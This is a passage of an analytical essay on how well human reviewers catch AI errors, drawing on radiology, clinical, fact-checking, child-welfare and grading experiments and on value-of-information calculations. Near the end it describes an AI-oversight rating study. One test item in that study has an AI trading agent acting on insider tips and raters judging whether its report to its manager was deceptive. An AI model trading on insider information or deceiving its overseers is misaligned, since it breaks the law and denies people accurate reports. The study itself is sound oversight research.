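Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, tested 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones on X-rays of the arm and hand. The researchers' AI had performed well in the laboratory but was right on only 12 of the 21 examinations in the experiment. They had drawn these examinations at random from a hospital's collection, rather than choosing ones the AI got wrong.

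Each participant was given three examinations to judge. They first judged the images without AI feedback, then saw a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the AI, and finally its verdict and its confidence as a percentage. The table compares their accuracy before any feedback and after the verdict.

| Participants | AI wrong, before | AI wrong, after | AI right, before | AI right, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
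| Students | 59% | 49% | 44% | 57% |
| Qualified radiographers | 69% | 64% | 51% | 65% |
| All | 62% | 58% | 49% | 63% |

The catch rate fell by only about five points, and the change was not statistically significant. Participants had already given their own answer before they saw the AI's verdict, which may have made them less willing to change it. They also had reason to doubt this AI, and average trust fell by 0.7 points on a scale from 0 to 5 in both groups over the experiment. The AI's stated confidence was little help in spotting errors, since it was 99.3% for one of the wrong verdicts.

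Before they saw any feedback, participants did better on the examinations the AI got wrong than on those it got right. This is the opposite of what correlated errors would produce, and it would make people useful reviewers of this AI. But only nine examinations had a wrong verdict, so a few easy ones could have produced the result. Participants' accuracy was also low throughout, perhaps because 43% of them viewed the X-rays on a mobile phone.

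### Experiments outside medicine

Fewer experiments in other fields have tested people with wrong outputs. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared a sample from the US military academy at West Point with one from the general public. One group followed wrong AI advice at a rate of 9.0% and the other at 3.9%, and both rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. When most advice is correct, people have many more chances to reject correct advice than to accept wrong advice, so these results don't mean that the catch rate was high.

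The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on annotations with suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if the correction took extra effort or if they had a favourable view of AI. Office software may therefore lower the catch rate if it lets a caseworker accept a decision with one click but requires a written justification to change it.

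Neither experiment tested people who review contracts, suspicious payments or program code for a living. Applying the medical catch rates to such work assumes that those reviewers respond to wrong outputs as clinicians do.

### Earlier experiments on mammograms

In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography*, Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004) studied how often readers fail when the software fails. They assembled mammograms from 60 patients, 30 of whom had cancer. The software had left nine of the cancers unmarked and in another eleven cases had marked only the wrong places.

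Twenty readers who saw the software's marks recalled 52% of the patients with cancer for further tests. The researchers couldn't tell whether the software had misled the readers or the cancers were unusually hard to see, so they asked 19 other readers to judge the same mammograms without the software. The table shows the share of patients with cancer that each group recalled.

| Software's output | Recalled by readers without the software | Recalled by readers with the software |
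|---|---|---|
| 10 cancers marked correctly | 90% | 81% |
| 11 cancers marked only in the wrong place | 66% | 53% |
| 9 cancers with no mark | 46% | 21% |

Across the 20 cancers that the software missed, the catch rate was 57% for readers without the software and 39% for readers with it. Unaided readers caught 90% of the cancers that the software marked correctly, so the cancers it missed tended to be harder for readers too. On these figures, shared difficulty lowered the catch rate by 33 points, and seeing the software's output lowered it by another 18.

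The 18-point gap is less certain because the researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random. Readers with the software also recalled fewer of the correctly marked cancers and fewer healthy patients, so they may have been more reluctant to recall anyone. If this reluctance explains the nine-point gap on correctly marked cancers and applied equally to the other cancers, only about nine of the 18 points are due to wrong output.

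Experienced readers later judged that six of the cancers were probably invisible on the mammogram. Excluding those six, readers still recalled 33% of the unmarked cancers with the software and 54% without it. The software put about two marks on an average case, most of them false, so readers may have taken an unmarked image as a sign that the patient was healthy.

The readers with the software had all taken part in an earlier British trial of it. In that trial, 50 readers judged 180 mammograms with and without the marks, and the marks made no significant difference to their average performance. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013) reanalysed the data in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* to see whether the average hid opposite effects. They scored each reader's unaided ability as the share of cancers recalled minus the share of healthy patients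 recalled. They measured a cancer's difficulty by the share of readers who missed it without the software.

With the software, the 44 weaker readers recalled 1.6 percentage points more of the 45 easier cancers. The six strongest readers recalled about 40% of the 15 harder cancers without the software and 14.5 percentage points fewer with it. The software had correctly marked only about a quarter of those harder cancers.

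The loss among the strongest readers is a tentative finding. It concerns six people, and the researchers chose the dividing lines between groups after seeing the effects. People picked for doing well in one test also tend to do worse in the next. Povyakalo and colleagues thought this had little influence, because a reader's ability score was only weakly related to the share of cancers they recalled. But they found no significant effect on the strongest readers among cancers the software had failed to mark, so the loss can't be traced directly to wrong outputs.

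The largest losses come from an experiment that Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale, with suggested ratings that they were told came from an AI. Sánchez's *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) reports that the first ten suggestions were right and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) reports that inexperienced radiologists chose the right rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong, compared with 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced radiologists.

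Like the trial by Qazi and colleagues, this comparison lacks an unaided baseline on the cases with wrong suggestions. The share of decisions that would have harmed or inconvenienced a patient may also be smaller than the share of wrong ratings. The scale has separate categories for a normal mammogram and one with a clearly harmless finding, but neither calls for further tests, so confusing the two would not lead to a wrong decision about the patient.

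An older meta-analysis, cited by Rosbach and colleagues, found a much milder effect. It estimated that wrong advice from clinical decision support raises the likelihood of an incorrect judgement by 26%. Clinicians who would be wrong on 20% of the cases alone would then be wrong on about 25%, and their catch rate would fall from 80% to about 75%. The studies covered tasks such as reading electrocardiograms and prescribing drugs. Together with the imaging experiments, the estimate suggests that no single number describes how much a wrong output lowers the catch rate.

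### Novices and experts

In most of these experiments, wrong outputs misled novices more than experts. The gap between residents and neuroradiologists was 43 points in Kim and colleagues' experiment when the false marks were visible, and the gap between the least and most experienced readers was 26 points in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment. Rosbach and colleagues also cite a 2005 experiment in which less experienced physicians were more likely to change a diagnosis when decision support contradicted it.

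The novices' unaided skill does not always explain this. With the program's marks hidden, Kim and colleagues' residents dismissed the false findings as often as the neuroradiologists did. The residents dismissed them less often when they saw the marks.

Novices also have more to gain from correct outputs. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026), an AI helped second-year medical students most where they were weakest, but the students didn't reliably distinguish its helpful influence from its harmful influence. *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* found that decision support could particularly help inexperienced clinicians. Among all its participants, accuracy was 62.5% when the system suggested the right diagnosis and 40.0% when it suggested the wrong one. Participants tended to feel more confident when using the system, but their confidence didn't depend on whether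 it was right.

In the reanalysis by Povyakalo and colleagues, the strongest readers lost the most, which seems to contradict this pattern. But the software can only make a reader miss a cancer that the reader would have found alone. Skilled reviewers provide most of the catches on the hardest cases, so they also have the most to lose there. Experts may therefore resist an obvious error better than novices and still miss difficult cases they would have caught without the software.

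*Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study with mostly nurses, found that participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations, although they trusted them less on average than the correct ones. The study contrasts this with an experiment in which 223 dermatologists relied mainly on their own judgement and gave more weight to correct AI advice than to wrong advice. The dermatologists were specialists judging images in their own field, whereas the nurses read short descriptions of primary care cases, so the difference could come from the task as much as from professional background.

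### Errors that arise in ordinary use

Two recent trials studied errors that the AI made on its own. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) had 13 family physicians interview simulated patients by voice in 260 consultations, while an assistant built on GPT-4o listened and suggested diagnoses. In 120 consultations chosen at random, the physician never saw the suggestions. Those consultations can be used to count how often a physician makes the same error as the AI without being influenced by it.

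The AI's main suggestion was wrong in 98 consultations. The physician's first diagnosis matched the wrong suggestion 57% of the time when it was visible and 40% when it was hidden. After adjustment, the difference was 17 points, but the plausible range was −3 to 37 points, so it could be due to chance. A physician who avoided the AI's diagnosis might still have given a different wrong one, so the catch rate was at most 43% with the suggestion visible and 60% with it hidden.

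So most of the agreement on wrong diagnoses would have occurred anyway. The cases were deliberately difficult, which probably increased the overlap. The assistant still helped overall. After adjustment, physicians included the right diagnosis among their three suggestions in 75% of consultations with the assistant and 62% without it. The gain was largest on the hardest cases, but on the easiest quarter of cases, physicians did about 8 points worse with the assistant.

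Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, found even less sign that wrong outputs influenced experts. Eight pathologists diagnosed 658 lung cases with and without an AI, four weeks apart. Their accuracy was 83.2% without the AI and 91.7% with it. In 93 of the aided readings, the pathologist's answer matched a wrong AI output. In 81 of those, the same pathologist was also wrong without the AI, and in the other 12 the pathologist was right without it. An observer who saw only the aided readings could have mistaken all 93 for automation bias.

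### How far the measured catch rates carry over

The table compares the main experiments. The figures for Qazi and colleagues are the estimates derived above, and those for Cusacovich and colleagues are upper limits.

| Experiment | Source of the wrong outputs | Share of outputs that were wrong | Catch rate, output hidden | Catch rate, output shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qazi and colleagues | Written by the researchers | 3 of 6 cases | not measured | 54% to 62% |
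| Dratsch and colleagues | Written by the researchers | 12 of 40 mammograms | not measured | 20% to 46% |
| Alberdi and colleagues | Real errors, specially selected | 20 of 30 cancers | 57% | 39% |
| Kim and colleagues | Real errors, specially selected | 10 of 20 scans | 64% | 52% |
| Rainey and colleagues | Real errors, not selected | 9 of 21 examinations | 62% | 58% |
| Cusacovich and colleagues | Real errors, not selected | 98 of 260 consultations | 60% | 43% |

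Errors that researchers invent can fall on easy cases, where a reviewer has good evidence against the output. A working machine makes more of its errors on hard cases, which people also tend to get wrong. This difference probably makes experiments with invented errors overstate the catch rate. Such experiments also overstate how many of the reviewers' failures the output caused, because they leave out cases the reviewers would have got wrong without it. The very low figures from Dratsch and colleagues do not fit the expectation of an inflated catch rate, but they depend on a strict definition of a right answer.

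In every experiment in the table, at least 30% of the outputs were wrong, whereas a system in routine use should err far less often. Reviewers who notice many errors become suspicious, as the falling trust in Rainey and colleagues' experiment suggests. This is another reason the measured catch rate is higher than it would be at work.

Some researchers reduced this bias by building trust first. The readers in Alberdi and colleagues' experiment knew the software from a trial in which it had missed far fewer cancers. Only ten of the 20 readers answered a questionnaire afterwards, and four of those thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as before.

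False alarms in screening are an exception because, in practice, they can outnumber correct alarms. Kim and colleagues considered a program that marks 91% of aneurysms but also falsely marks 16.5% of scans without one. If 2% of patients have an aneurysm, only about one marked scan in ten contains a real one, compared with half of the scans in the experiment. Radiologists who learn this from experience should dismiss more marks, so the experiment may understate the catch rate for false alarms.

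The proportion of patients with cancer can also distort the results. Half of the patients in Alberdi and colleagues' set had cancer, while radiologists in a large Swedish screening trial that Sánchez reviews found it in only five or six of every 1,000 women. Readers who expect many cancers probably search harder and recall more patients, so they would catch more of the cancers the machine missed than they would in routine screening. This can't explain the difference between Alberdi and colleagues' two groups, since both read the same set.

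Participants in an experiment may take less care than they would at work, because a wrong answer harms no patient. That would make the measured catch rate too low. But Kim and colleagues suspected that their measured rate was too high, because their radiologists knew they were looking for aneurysms and did not have a normal day's workload.

Legal responsibility can make reviewers' catch rate higher or lower at work than in the laboratory, depending on the error. Two of the radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up a marked finding even if they doubted it, for fear of legal trouble. Such fear would lower the catch rate for false alarms. When the machine has missed a disease, the same fear gives the reviewer a reason to keep searching, which may raise the catch rate.

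Simulated outputs add further uncertainty. A researcher can make a wrong diagnosis consistent and plausible, while a real system's error may come with a contradiction or a low confidence score that alerts the reviewer. In that case, the experiment underestimates the catch rate. An experiment with written advice may also overestimate the catch rate, because the advice can't respond to the reviewer, whereas a current AI agent can argue for its answer, as the agents in Anthropic's trial did.

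The label on the advice may matter less than its content. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice and the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Physicians were significantly less accurate when the advice was wrong, under either label. An organisation that shows reviewers a colleague's answer instead of the machine's may therefore miss as many errors.

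## What the reviewer knows that the machine does not

In most of those experiments, the reviewers judged the same images or case descriptions as the machine. A caseworker often has more information. A claimant may have told the caseworker by phone that a job ended last month, while the software has only last quarter's payroll records. Evidence that the reviewer has and the machine lacks is called private information. It is the strongest argument for review, because even a perfect model of the payroll records would get this claim wrong.

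### What a second source of evidence is worth

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, define the value of information as the largest reduction in expected loss that anyone could achieve by using it as well as possible. They ask how much an AI's output adds to what a person already knows, but the definition also works in the other direction. Let R(A) be the lowest expected loss achievable with the machine's output alone, and R(A, H) the lowest achievable with the output and the reviewer's information together. Then

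value of the reviewer's information = R(A) − R(A, H)

This value is never negative, because a decision-maker can always ignore information that doesn't help. It is the most the reviewer's information could save, before subtracting the cost of the reviewer's time. A reviewer who combines the two sources badly will save less and may make the decisions worse.

Suppose the software gets 100 of 1,000 claims wrong, 60 because the records are out of date and 40 because it misread accurate records. A caseworker who rereads the same records can correct at most the 40, except by luck. If a wrong decision costs 500 dollars, rereading is worth up to 20 dollars per claim. It would be worth nothing if the software improved enough to stop misreading records. If phoning employers exposes 45 of the 60 outdated records, the calls are worth 22.50 dollars per claim, less their cost, and they would be worth the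 same after the software improved.

Two sources of information can also be worth more together than separately. Amin and colleagues give the example of a rare disease that physicians treat only when sufficiently sure of it. Suppose 1% of patients have the disease and physicians treat when its probability is above 50%. A shadow on an X-ray is 20 times as likely in a patient with the disease as in one without it. Seeing the shadow raises the odds from 1:99 to 20:99, a probability of 17%, so the X-ray alone never leads to treatment. Neither would an independent blood test of the same strength, but a positive result on both tests would raise the odds to 400:99, a probability of 80%, and physicians would treat.

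By contrast, a second reading of the same X-ray adds almost nothing if the first reader saw the shadow correctly, so the probability of disease stays near 17%. A physician who mistook the second reading for new evidence would put the probability at 80% and treat a patient who probably didn't have the disease.

An organisation can estimate from its records how much its reviewers add. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that trains one statistical model to predict the right answer from the AI's predictions alone, and another to predict it from both the AI's predictions and the human decisions. The value of the human decisions, once the AI's output is known, is how much better the second model would decide than the first. The method assumes that any information people use shows up as variation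 in their decisions, so it can't detect information that a reviewer had but ignored, such as a phone call to a caseworker.

### Radiologists with and without patient histories

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) measured the effects of private information and AI assistance in the same experiment. In it, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients. Each radiologist worked under four conditions: with the X-ray alone, with the AI's predictions added, with the patient's clinical history added, and with both added. The history contained the treating doctor's notes and the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. The AI was a research system from 2019 that gave a probability for each possible finding. It used only the X-ray, so the history was the radiologists' private information.

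The radiologists estimated the probability of each finding and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. Agarwal and colleagues compared these answers with the average judgement of five experienced chest specialists, who had both the X-ray and the history. One group of radiologists assessed different patients under each of the four conditions. A second group assessed the same patients under all four, at least two weeks apart, and a third assessed each patient first without the AI and then with it.

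Having the patient's history brought the radiologists' probabilities 4% closer to the specialists' verdict, a modest but statistically significant gain. Some of the treating doctors' notes contained almost no clinical information, so the average includes patients whose history could hardly have helped. The specialists also considered the history in reaching their verdict, which favours radiologists who had it. That is an advantage of the design if the history points to the right diagnosis, as a persistent cough can by helping to distinguish pneumonia from cancer.

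Seeing the AI's predictions did not make the radiologists more accurate on average, although the AI was more accurate than 78% of them. They did take the predictions into account, since the gap between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18% when they could see them. Their accuracy rose when the AI's prediction was a confident one that a finding was absent, but fell when the prediction was uncertain, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. Readings also took about 4% longer with the predictions.

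The radiologists' judgements still contained information the AI lacked. On a standard measure of accuracy that runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect classification, the AI scored 0.85. A statistical combination of its predictions with the judgements that radiologists made using the history scored 0.88. The radiologists who saw both the history and the AI's predictions did not achieve this improvement.

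### Counting the same evidence twice

To find out why, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a model of how the radiologists revised their opinions:

log odds after seeing the AI = d × own log odds + b × strength of the AI's evidence

The strength of the AI's evidence is the logarithm of a ratio: the probability of its prediction when the finding is present, divided by the probability of the same prediction when the finding is absent. A radiologist who combined the sources correctly would have b and d equal to 1, and would count only the new part of the AI's evidence.

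The best-fitting model had b at 0.26 and d at 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI far too little weight compared with their own view. Evidence that should have multiplied the odds of disease by ten multiplied them by only about 1.8. Agarwal and colleagues call this automation neglect. They proved that with d equal to 1, this mistake alone could never make a radiologist's decisions worse than having no AI, because the radiologist still adjusts in the right direction, just not far enough.

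The second mistake can move radiologists' estimates in the wrong direction. In the best-fitting model, radiologists also treated the AI's prediction as independent of what they had seen, even though both came from the same X-ray. Suppose a finding is present in 15% of patients and the AI gives it a probability of 30%. Taken alone, that prediction is a reason to raise the estimate above 15%. But a radiologist who has already noticed a shadow and put the probability at 50% may have reason to lower it, because the AI assessed the same shadow and gave a lower probability. In the experiment, radiologists who saw AI predictions between 20% and 60% raised their own probabilities on average, when correct use of both sources would have lowered them.

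Agarwal and colleagues estimated that treating the evidence as independent would move the radiologist in the wrong direction in 22.5% of readings. In those readings, seeing the AI's prediction made radiologists less accurate. They became much more accurate in the 25% of readings where this mistake would move them in the right direction without overshooting. In the remaining half, where it would move them in the right direction but too far, they became slightly less accurate. This pattern is good evidence for the second mistake, since neglecting the AI would not by itself make radiologists less accurate.

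The two mistakes affect how an organisation should divide the work. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the best way to assign cases for one finding, airspace opacity, when a radiologist's reading costs 10 dollars. If a missed finding costs less than about 100 dollars, the AI should decide almost every case. If a missed finding is costly enough, radiologists should take part in 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. If radiologists combined the evidence correctly, they should see the prediction in nearly every case that the AI didn't decide alone.

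The amount of shared evidence matters in theory too. Amin and colleagues modelled a person who treats an AI's recommendation as independent of their own information, and varied how much of the AI's information the person already had. When that share is low, even this person benefits from the recommendation. When it is intermediate, a weak AI makes the person's decisions worse, and only a sufficiently strong one improves them. When it is high, the organisation should let either the person or the AI decide, and never show the person the AI's answer. The model also implies that the AI should eventually decide alone if it keeps improving while the person's way of combining evidence stays the same.

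Alex Moehring suggests training AI tools to focus on information that their users aren't already using, in an interview about the radiology experiment (Krass 2025, *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings*). Such a tool might be less accurate alone but more useful to a radiologist. An experiment by Guo, Wu and colleagues supports the idea. AI models improved people's decisions more when the models' predictions contained more information that the people lacked.

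### Fact-checkers and a language model

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, studied a task in which people could look for private information themselves. They asked 1,501 online participants to judge whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. Participants saw the probability that GPT-4o, a language model without internet access, gave to each statement being true, and they could search the web before answering. The researchers had adjusted these probabilities so that, for example, 70% of the statements given a probability of 70% were true. Participants earned 35 cents for each correct answer and had a chance of a larger prize.

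Participants were right on 73.5% of statements, almost exactly the 73.3% they would have achieved by copying the AI. But they did better than the AI when it was uncertain and worse when it was confident. When the AI gave a probability of 50%, copying it would have been no better than tossing a coin, but participants were right 62% of the time. When the probability was below 33% or above 69%, they were right less often than the AI.

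The participants trusted themselves too much. Of the statements they reported as definitely false, 29% were true. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky estimated that correcting this overconfidence would raise accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while correcting the participants' neglect of the AI would raise it by only 0.1. The radiologists, by contrast, weighted their own judgement about right but gave the AI too little weight. Both groups followed the AI less than they should have, but for different reasons, so the remedies can differ.

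Participants also put in less effort when the AI was confident, spending about 40% less time on a statement it was certain was true than on one it rated at 50%. The models of reviewers' effort predict a stronger version of this reduced searching. The drop in effort did little damage here, since seeing the AI's predictions noticeably weakened participants' own evidence only on statements the AI was confident were false.

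The researchers used the first set of results to calculate the best division of labour. The AI should decide alone when its predicted probability is below 33% or above 69%, and people should decide the rest with the AI's prediction shown to them. The researchers then tested this policy and several others on about 2,000 new participants.

| Policy | Statements classified correctly |
|---|---|
| People decide everything without the AI's prediction | 68.9% |
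| People decide everything and see the prediction | 72.3% |
| AI decides everything | 73.3% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest without the prediction | 74.7% |
| AI decides confident cases, people decide the rest and see the prediction | 74.9% |

The best policy was more accurate than having either people or the AI decide everything, and it cut the human time per statement from about 45 seconds to 20. Nearly all the gain came from choosing which cases people decided. Showing them the prediction on those cases added 0.2 points, which could be due to chance. Disclosing an uncertain prediction could help only a little, because it contains little information. It also carried little risk, because the participants' judgements were only weakly correlated with the AI's (0.13 to 0.20, after controlling for whether the statement was true).

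The advantage that people had in this experiment would be much smaller with a stronger model. In an August 2026 version of the paper, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky repeated the calculation for GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model that could search the web itself and classified 86.4% of the statements correctly. The best policy would send people 14% of statements instead of 45%, and their contribution over full automation would fall from 2.3 percentage points to 0.4. The calculation assumes that people would respond to a given probability from the new model as they did to the same probability from the old one.

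When the researchers checked 20 of the new model's disagreements with the reference answers, they found that 12 involved a wrong or ambiguous reference answer. Some of the model's apparent errors were therefore not errors, so people may have even less room to help than the calculation suggests.

Whether information is private therefore depends on the machine. Web pages stopped being private once the model could search for them. A patient's history will stop being private when a hospital gives it to the AI, though Agarwal and colleagues say this is hard for legal and practical reasons. What a claimant said on an unrecorded phone call may stay private for longer.

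### Screeners who overrode faulty scores

The best evidence from real work comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff there use a risk score from 1 to 20 to help decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. The score is based on administrative records and predicts whether a child will be placed outside the home or reported again. When the predicted risk of placement is high enough, the system labels the case a mandatory investigation, and the screener needs a supervisor's approval to close it.

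After the county introduced the tool in 2016, a fault made some database queries return zeros, so screeners saw wrong scores on some cases. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculates the scores the tool should have displayed and compares them with what the screeners did.

When the displayed score was too low, the screeners largely made up for it. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the others. The county provided services to the family in more than half of the investigated cases whose scores were too low, compared with 15% of the others in that range. Social workers made that decision after visiting the family, so it is some evidence that the screeners had recognised a real risk.

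Screeners also rejected many false alarms. They investigated 57% of the cases that the system wrongly labelled mandatory and overrode the other 43%, even though each override needed a supervisor's approval. But their rate of wrongful overrides was also high. They investigated only 66% of all cases labelled mandatory, including the wrong ones, so they must have overridden somewhat less than 34% of the correct labels. Much of their apparent skill at catching false alarms could be a general readiness to override the label.

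The screeners could correct the scores because they had heard the call and could look up the family's records, which were correct in the county's data system. De-Arteaga and colleagues also pointed out that these screeners had learned the job before the tool existed. New staff who had always worked with a score might be less able to notice a wrong one.

These errors may have been easier to catch than those in ordinary use. A data fault can affect a case with clear evidence as easily as one without. Once engineers repair the fault, many of the tool's remaining mistakes will involve families whose records and calls give little sign of what will happen later. What screeners learn from the call will still help with some of those, but their access to correct records will no longer be an advantage.

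### Teachers who distrusted the AI and kept its grades

Reviewers can have a low opinion of a machine and still accept its errors. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave 1,339 teachers in Greece a pupil's exercise with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. The researchers randomly varied whether they attributed the mark to a colleague or to an AI, and whether it was too harsh (the fair mark was 8) or too lenient (the fair mark was 2). Teachers could easily work out the fair mark because each of the pupil's five answers was labelled correct or incorrect.

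A teacher who left the mark at 5 would be three points away from the fair mark. When the original mark was too harsh, teachers ended up an average of 1.4 points from the fair mark if they thought the original came from a colleague and 1.6 if they thought it came from an AI. After adjustment for the teachers' characteristics, the AI label increased the gap by 22%. When the original mark was too lenient, the label made no significant difference.

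Yet the teachers rated the AI less favourably than the colleague, and on average were slightly unwilling to let AI grade pupils' work. Asking reviewers how much they trust the software may therefore reveal little about how often they will correct it. The experiment is weak evidence of how large the effect is in real schools, because each teacher marked one invented exercise and no pupil received the mark. It also gave teachers no private information. All the evidence was on the page, and many still didn't correct the mark fully.

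### Too little reliance on average, too much on errors

These results and those of the experiments on wrong outputs, in which reviewers followed the machine too readily, can both be true of the same reviewer, though they seem to conflict. Suppose a machine is right on 90% of yes-or-no cases and a reviewer working alone is right on 80%, with independent errors. Out of 1,000 cases, they disagree on 260. The machine is right in 180 of these and the reviewer in 80. The table shows what happens if the reviewer sees the machine's answer and switches to it in some of the disagreements.

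| When the reviewer switches to the machine's answer | Machine errors caught, out of 100 | Correct outputs wrongly overridden, out of 900 | Final errors per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 80 | 180 | 200 |
| In half of disagreements, at random | 40 | 90 | 150 |
| Always | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| In 90% of those where the machine is right and 20% of those where it is wrong | 64 | 18 | 54 |

The reviewer who switches half the time relies on the machine too little, since always switching would reduce the final errors from 150 to 100. But the same reviewer also accepts half of the machine errors they would have caught alone. A researcher who measured overall accuracy would conclude that the reviewer relies on the machine too little, while one who tested only wrong outputs would conclude the opposite.

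The last row describes a reviewer who can tell which answer to trust, for instance because they have private information about some of the cases. This reviewer switches in 68% of disagreements, more than the reviewer who switches at random, yet catches 24 more of the machine's errors and ends with 54 final errors, compared with 100 for the reviewer who always switches. The value of review therefore depends on how much more often reviewers follow the machine when it is right than when it is wrong, and average reliance on the machine is a poor guide to it.

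The two problems can also occur on different cases. The fact-checkers lost most by resisting confident predictions, and the radiologists by moving the wrong way after uncertain ones. Training reviewers to trust the AI more would help with the first problem but could worsen the second.

### When a model understates the value of review

An expected-cost model can undervalue review if it takes the reviewer's error rate from a test that removes the reviewer's private information. If an agency tests its caseworkers on old claim files, for example, the test leaves out the phone calls and office visits that accompanied the claims. The measured error rate h will then be too high for caseworkers who can use that information at work. Catch rates from experiments in which reviewers and machine had the same evidence may be too low for the same reason. But the size of the correction needs to be measured.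 In the radiology experiment, the whole clinical history improved the average judgement by only 4%.

An average can also hide a small group of cases in which the reviewer knows much more. Suppose claimants call the caseworker about roughly 5% of claims, and on those claims the software is wrong 30% of the time and the caseworker 10%. On the rest, the software is wrong 9% of the time and the caseworker 12%. With the usual costs of 500 dollars per error and 8 dollars per review, letting caseworkers decide every claim loses about 17 dollars per claim, so a model that used only the averages would recommend no review. But reviewing only the claims with a call gains 92 dollars per reviewed claim. The software can't identify these claims from its own uncertainty if it has no record of the call, so the caseworker needs a way to ask for the case.

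The choice of reference answer also affects how often reviewers appear to be wrong. If the county in De-Arteaga and colleagues' study had scored its screeners against the recalculated risk score, a screener who closed a high-scoring case because the caller had withdrawn the allegation would have appeared to make a mistake. The score also covers only part of what the screeners had to consider, and De-Arteaga and colleagues note that recent investigations and the content of the call were legitimate reasons to depart from it. A model that counts every such departure as a wrongful override will overestimate w and underestimate the value of review.

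Finally, a machine error rate measured in normal operation leaves out the days when something breaks. In the original claims example, the software is wrong on 10% of claims, a caseworker who doesn't see its output is wrong on 8%, and each review is worth 2 dollars. If a failed data feed makes the software wrong on half of all claims for one week a year, and caseworkers still have the correct records, each review in that week is worth 202 dollars. That week raises the average value of a review over the year from 2 dollars to almost 6.

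## The value of review recalculated from measured catch rates

To work out what a review is worth, an organisation needs to know how often reviewers correct the machine's errors and how often they overturn its right answers, both when they can see its output and when they can't. Most experiments measure only some of these rates, and Alberdi and colleagues' catch rates for mammograms are based on just 20 cancers. A much larger study from 2026 gives every rate in the value formula. An earlier study tests whether people judge a case differently when they know that a machine has passed it to them.

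### Raters who check AI systems

For *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Sander Shi, Miranda Christ and colleagues collected 35,613 judgements from 416 online raters on 3,957 items. The items resemble AI oversight work, such as deciding whether a household robot should carry out an instruction or whether an AI assistant's message was deceptive. Three raters answered each item in each condition, and their most common answer counted as the committee's. The researchers compared the committees with two language models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, both weaker than the best current models.

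The table divides every 100 items by whether Sonnet and the unaided committee were right.

| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee right | 49.8 | 12.7 | 62.5 |
| Committee wrong | 15.5 | 22.0 | 37.5 |
| Total | 65.3 | 34.7 | 100 |

The committees were right on 62.5% of all items but on only 36.7% of those that Sonnet got wrong. Even so, human and model errors were less correlated (phi = 0.41) than the two models' errors were with each other (phi = 0.60). Although Gemini was slightly more accurate overall, the committees corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight datasets.

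Other raters had help from a model. Some saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short rationale. Shi and colleagues shuffled the candidates and hid the model's confidence to discourage raters from deferring to its first choice, but the catch rate was still only 20.6%. Others worked with Gemini, which split each question into smaller ones and filled in the answers it was confident about. They caught 21.8% of Gemini's errors, while unaided committees caught 36.2%. Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7% with the candidate answers and 64.5% with the smaller questions, because both groups did better on items the model got right.

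In one item, an AI trading agent bought shares after receiving insider tips, then sent its manager a report that mentioned the tips. The question was whether the report was deceptive. The reference answer was "no", and all three unaided raters agreed. The candidate list gave reasons for both "yes" and "no", and all three raters who saw it chose "yes". They were less confident than the unaided raters, so they seem to have followed the model's first choice despite their doubts.

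The comparison between aided and unaided raters is observational. Shi and colleagues recruited them in separate studies and had no record of random assignment, so the groups may have differed in skill or effort. On the household robot tasks, 11 people made all the unaided judgements, while 43 worked with the smaller questions.

The raters also didn't always see the answer the researchers used to calculate the catch rate. On two datasets, the models could search the web when they answered alone but not when they assisted raters. On one, a set of factual questions, the candidate list lowered the committees' accuracy by 26.3 points. Part of the drop in the catch rate may therefore come from poor advice rather than from raters copying the error the researchers counted.

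Shi and colleagues found and corrected two faults that would have distorted the comparison further. On one dataset, some older ratings had given the unaided committees about seven votes per question and the aided ones three, which made unaided people look more accurate. On another, the software that read the answers had discarded 26% of unaided responses because of their format, but almost none from raters who worked with the smaller questions.

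### The same figures in the value formula

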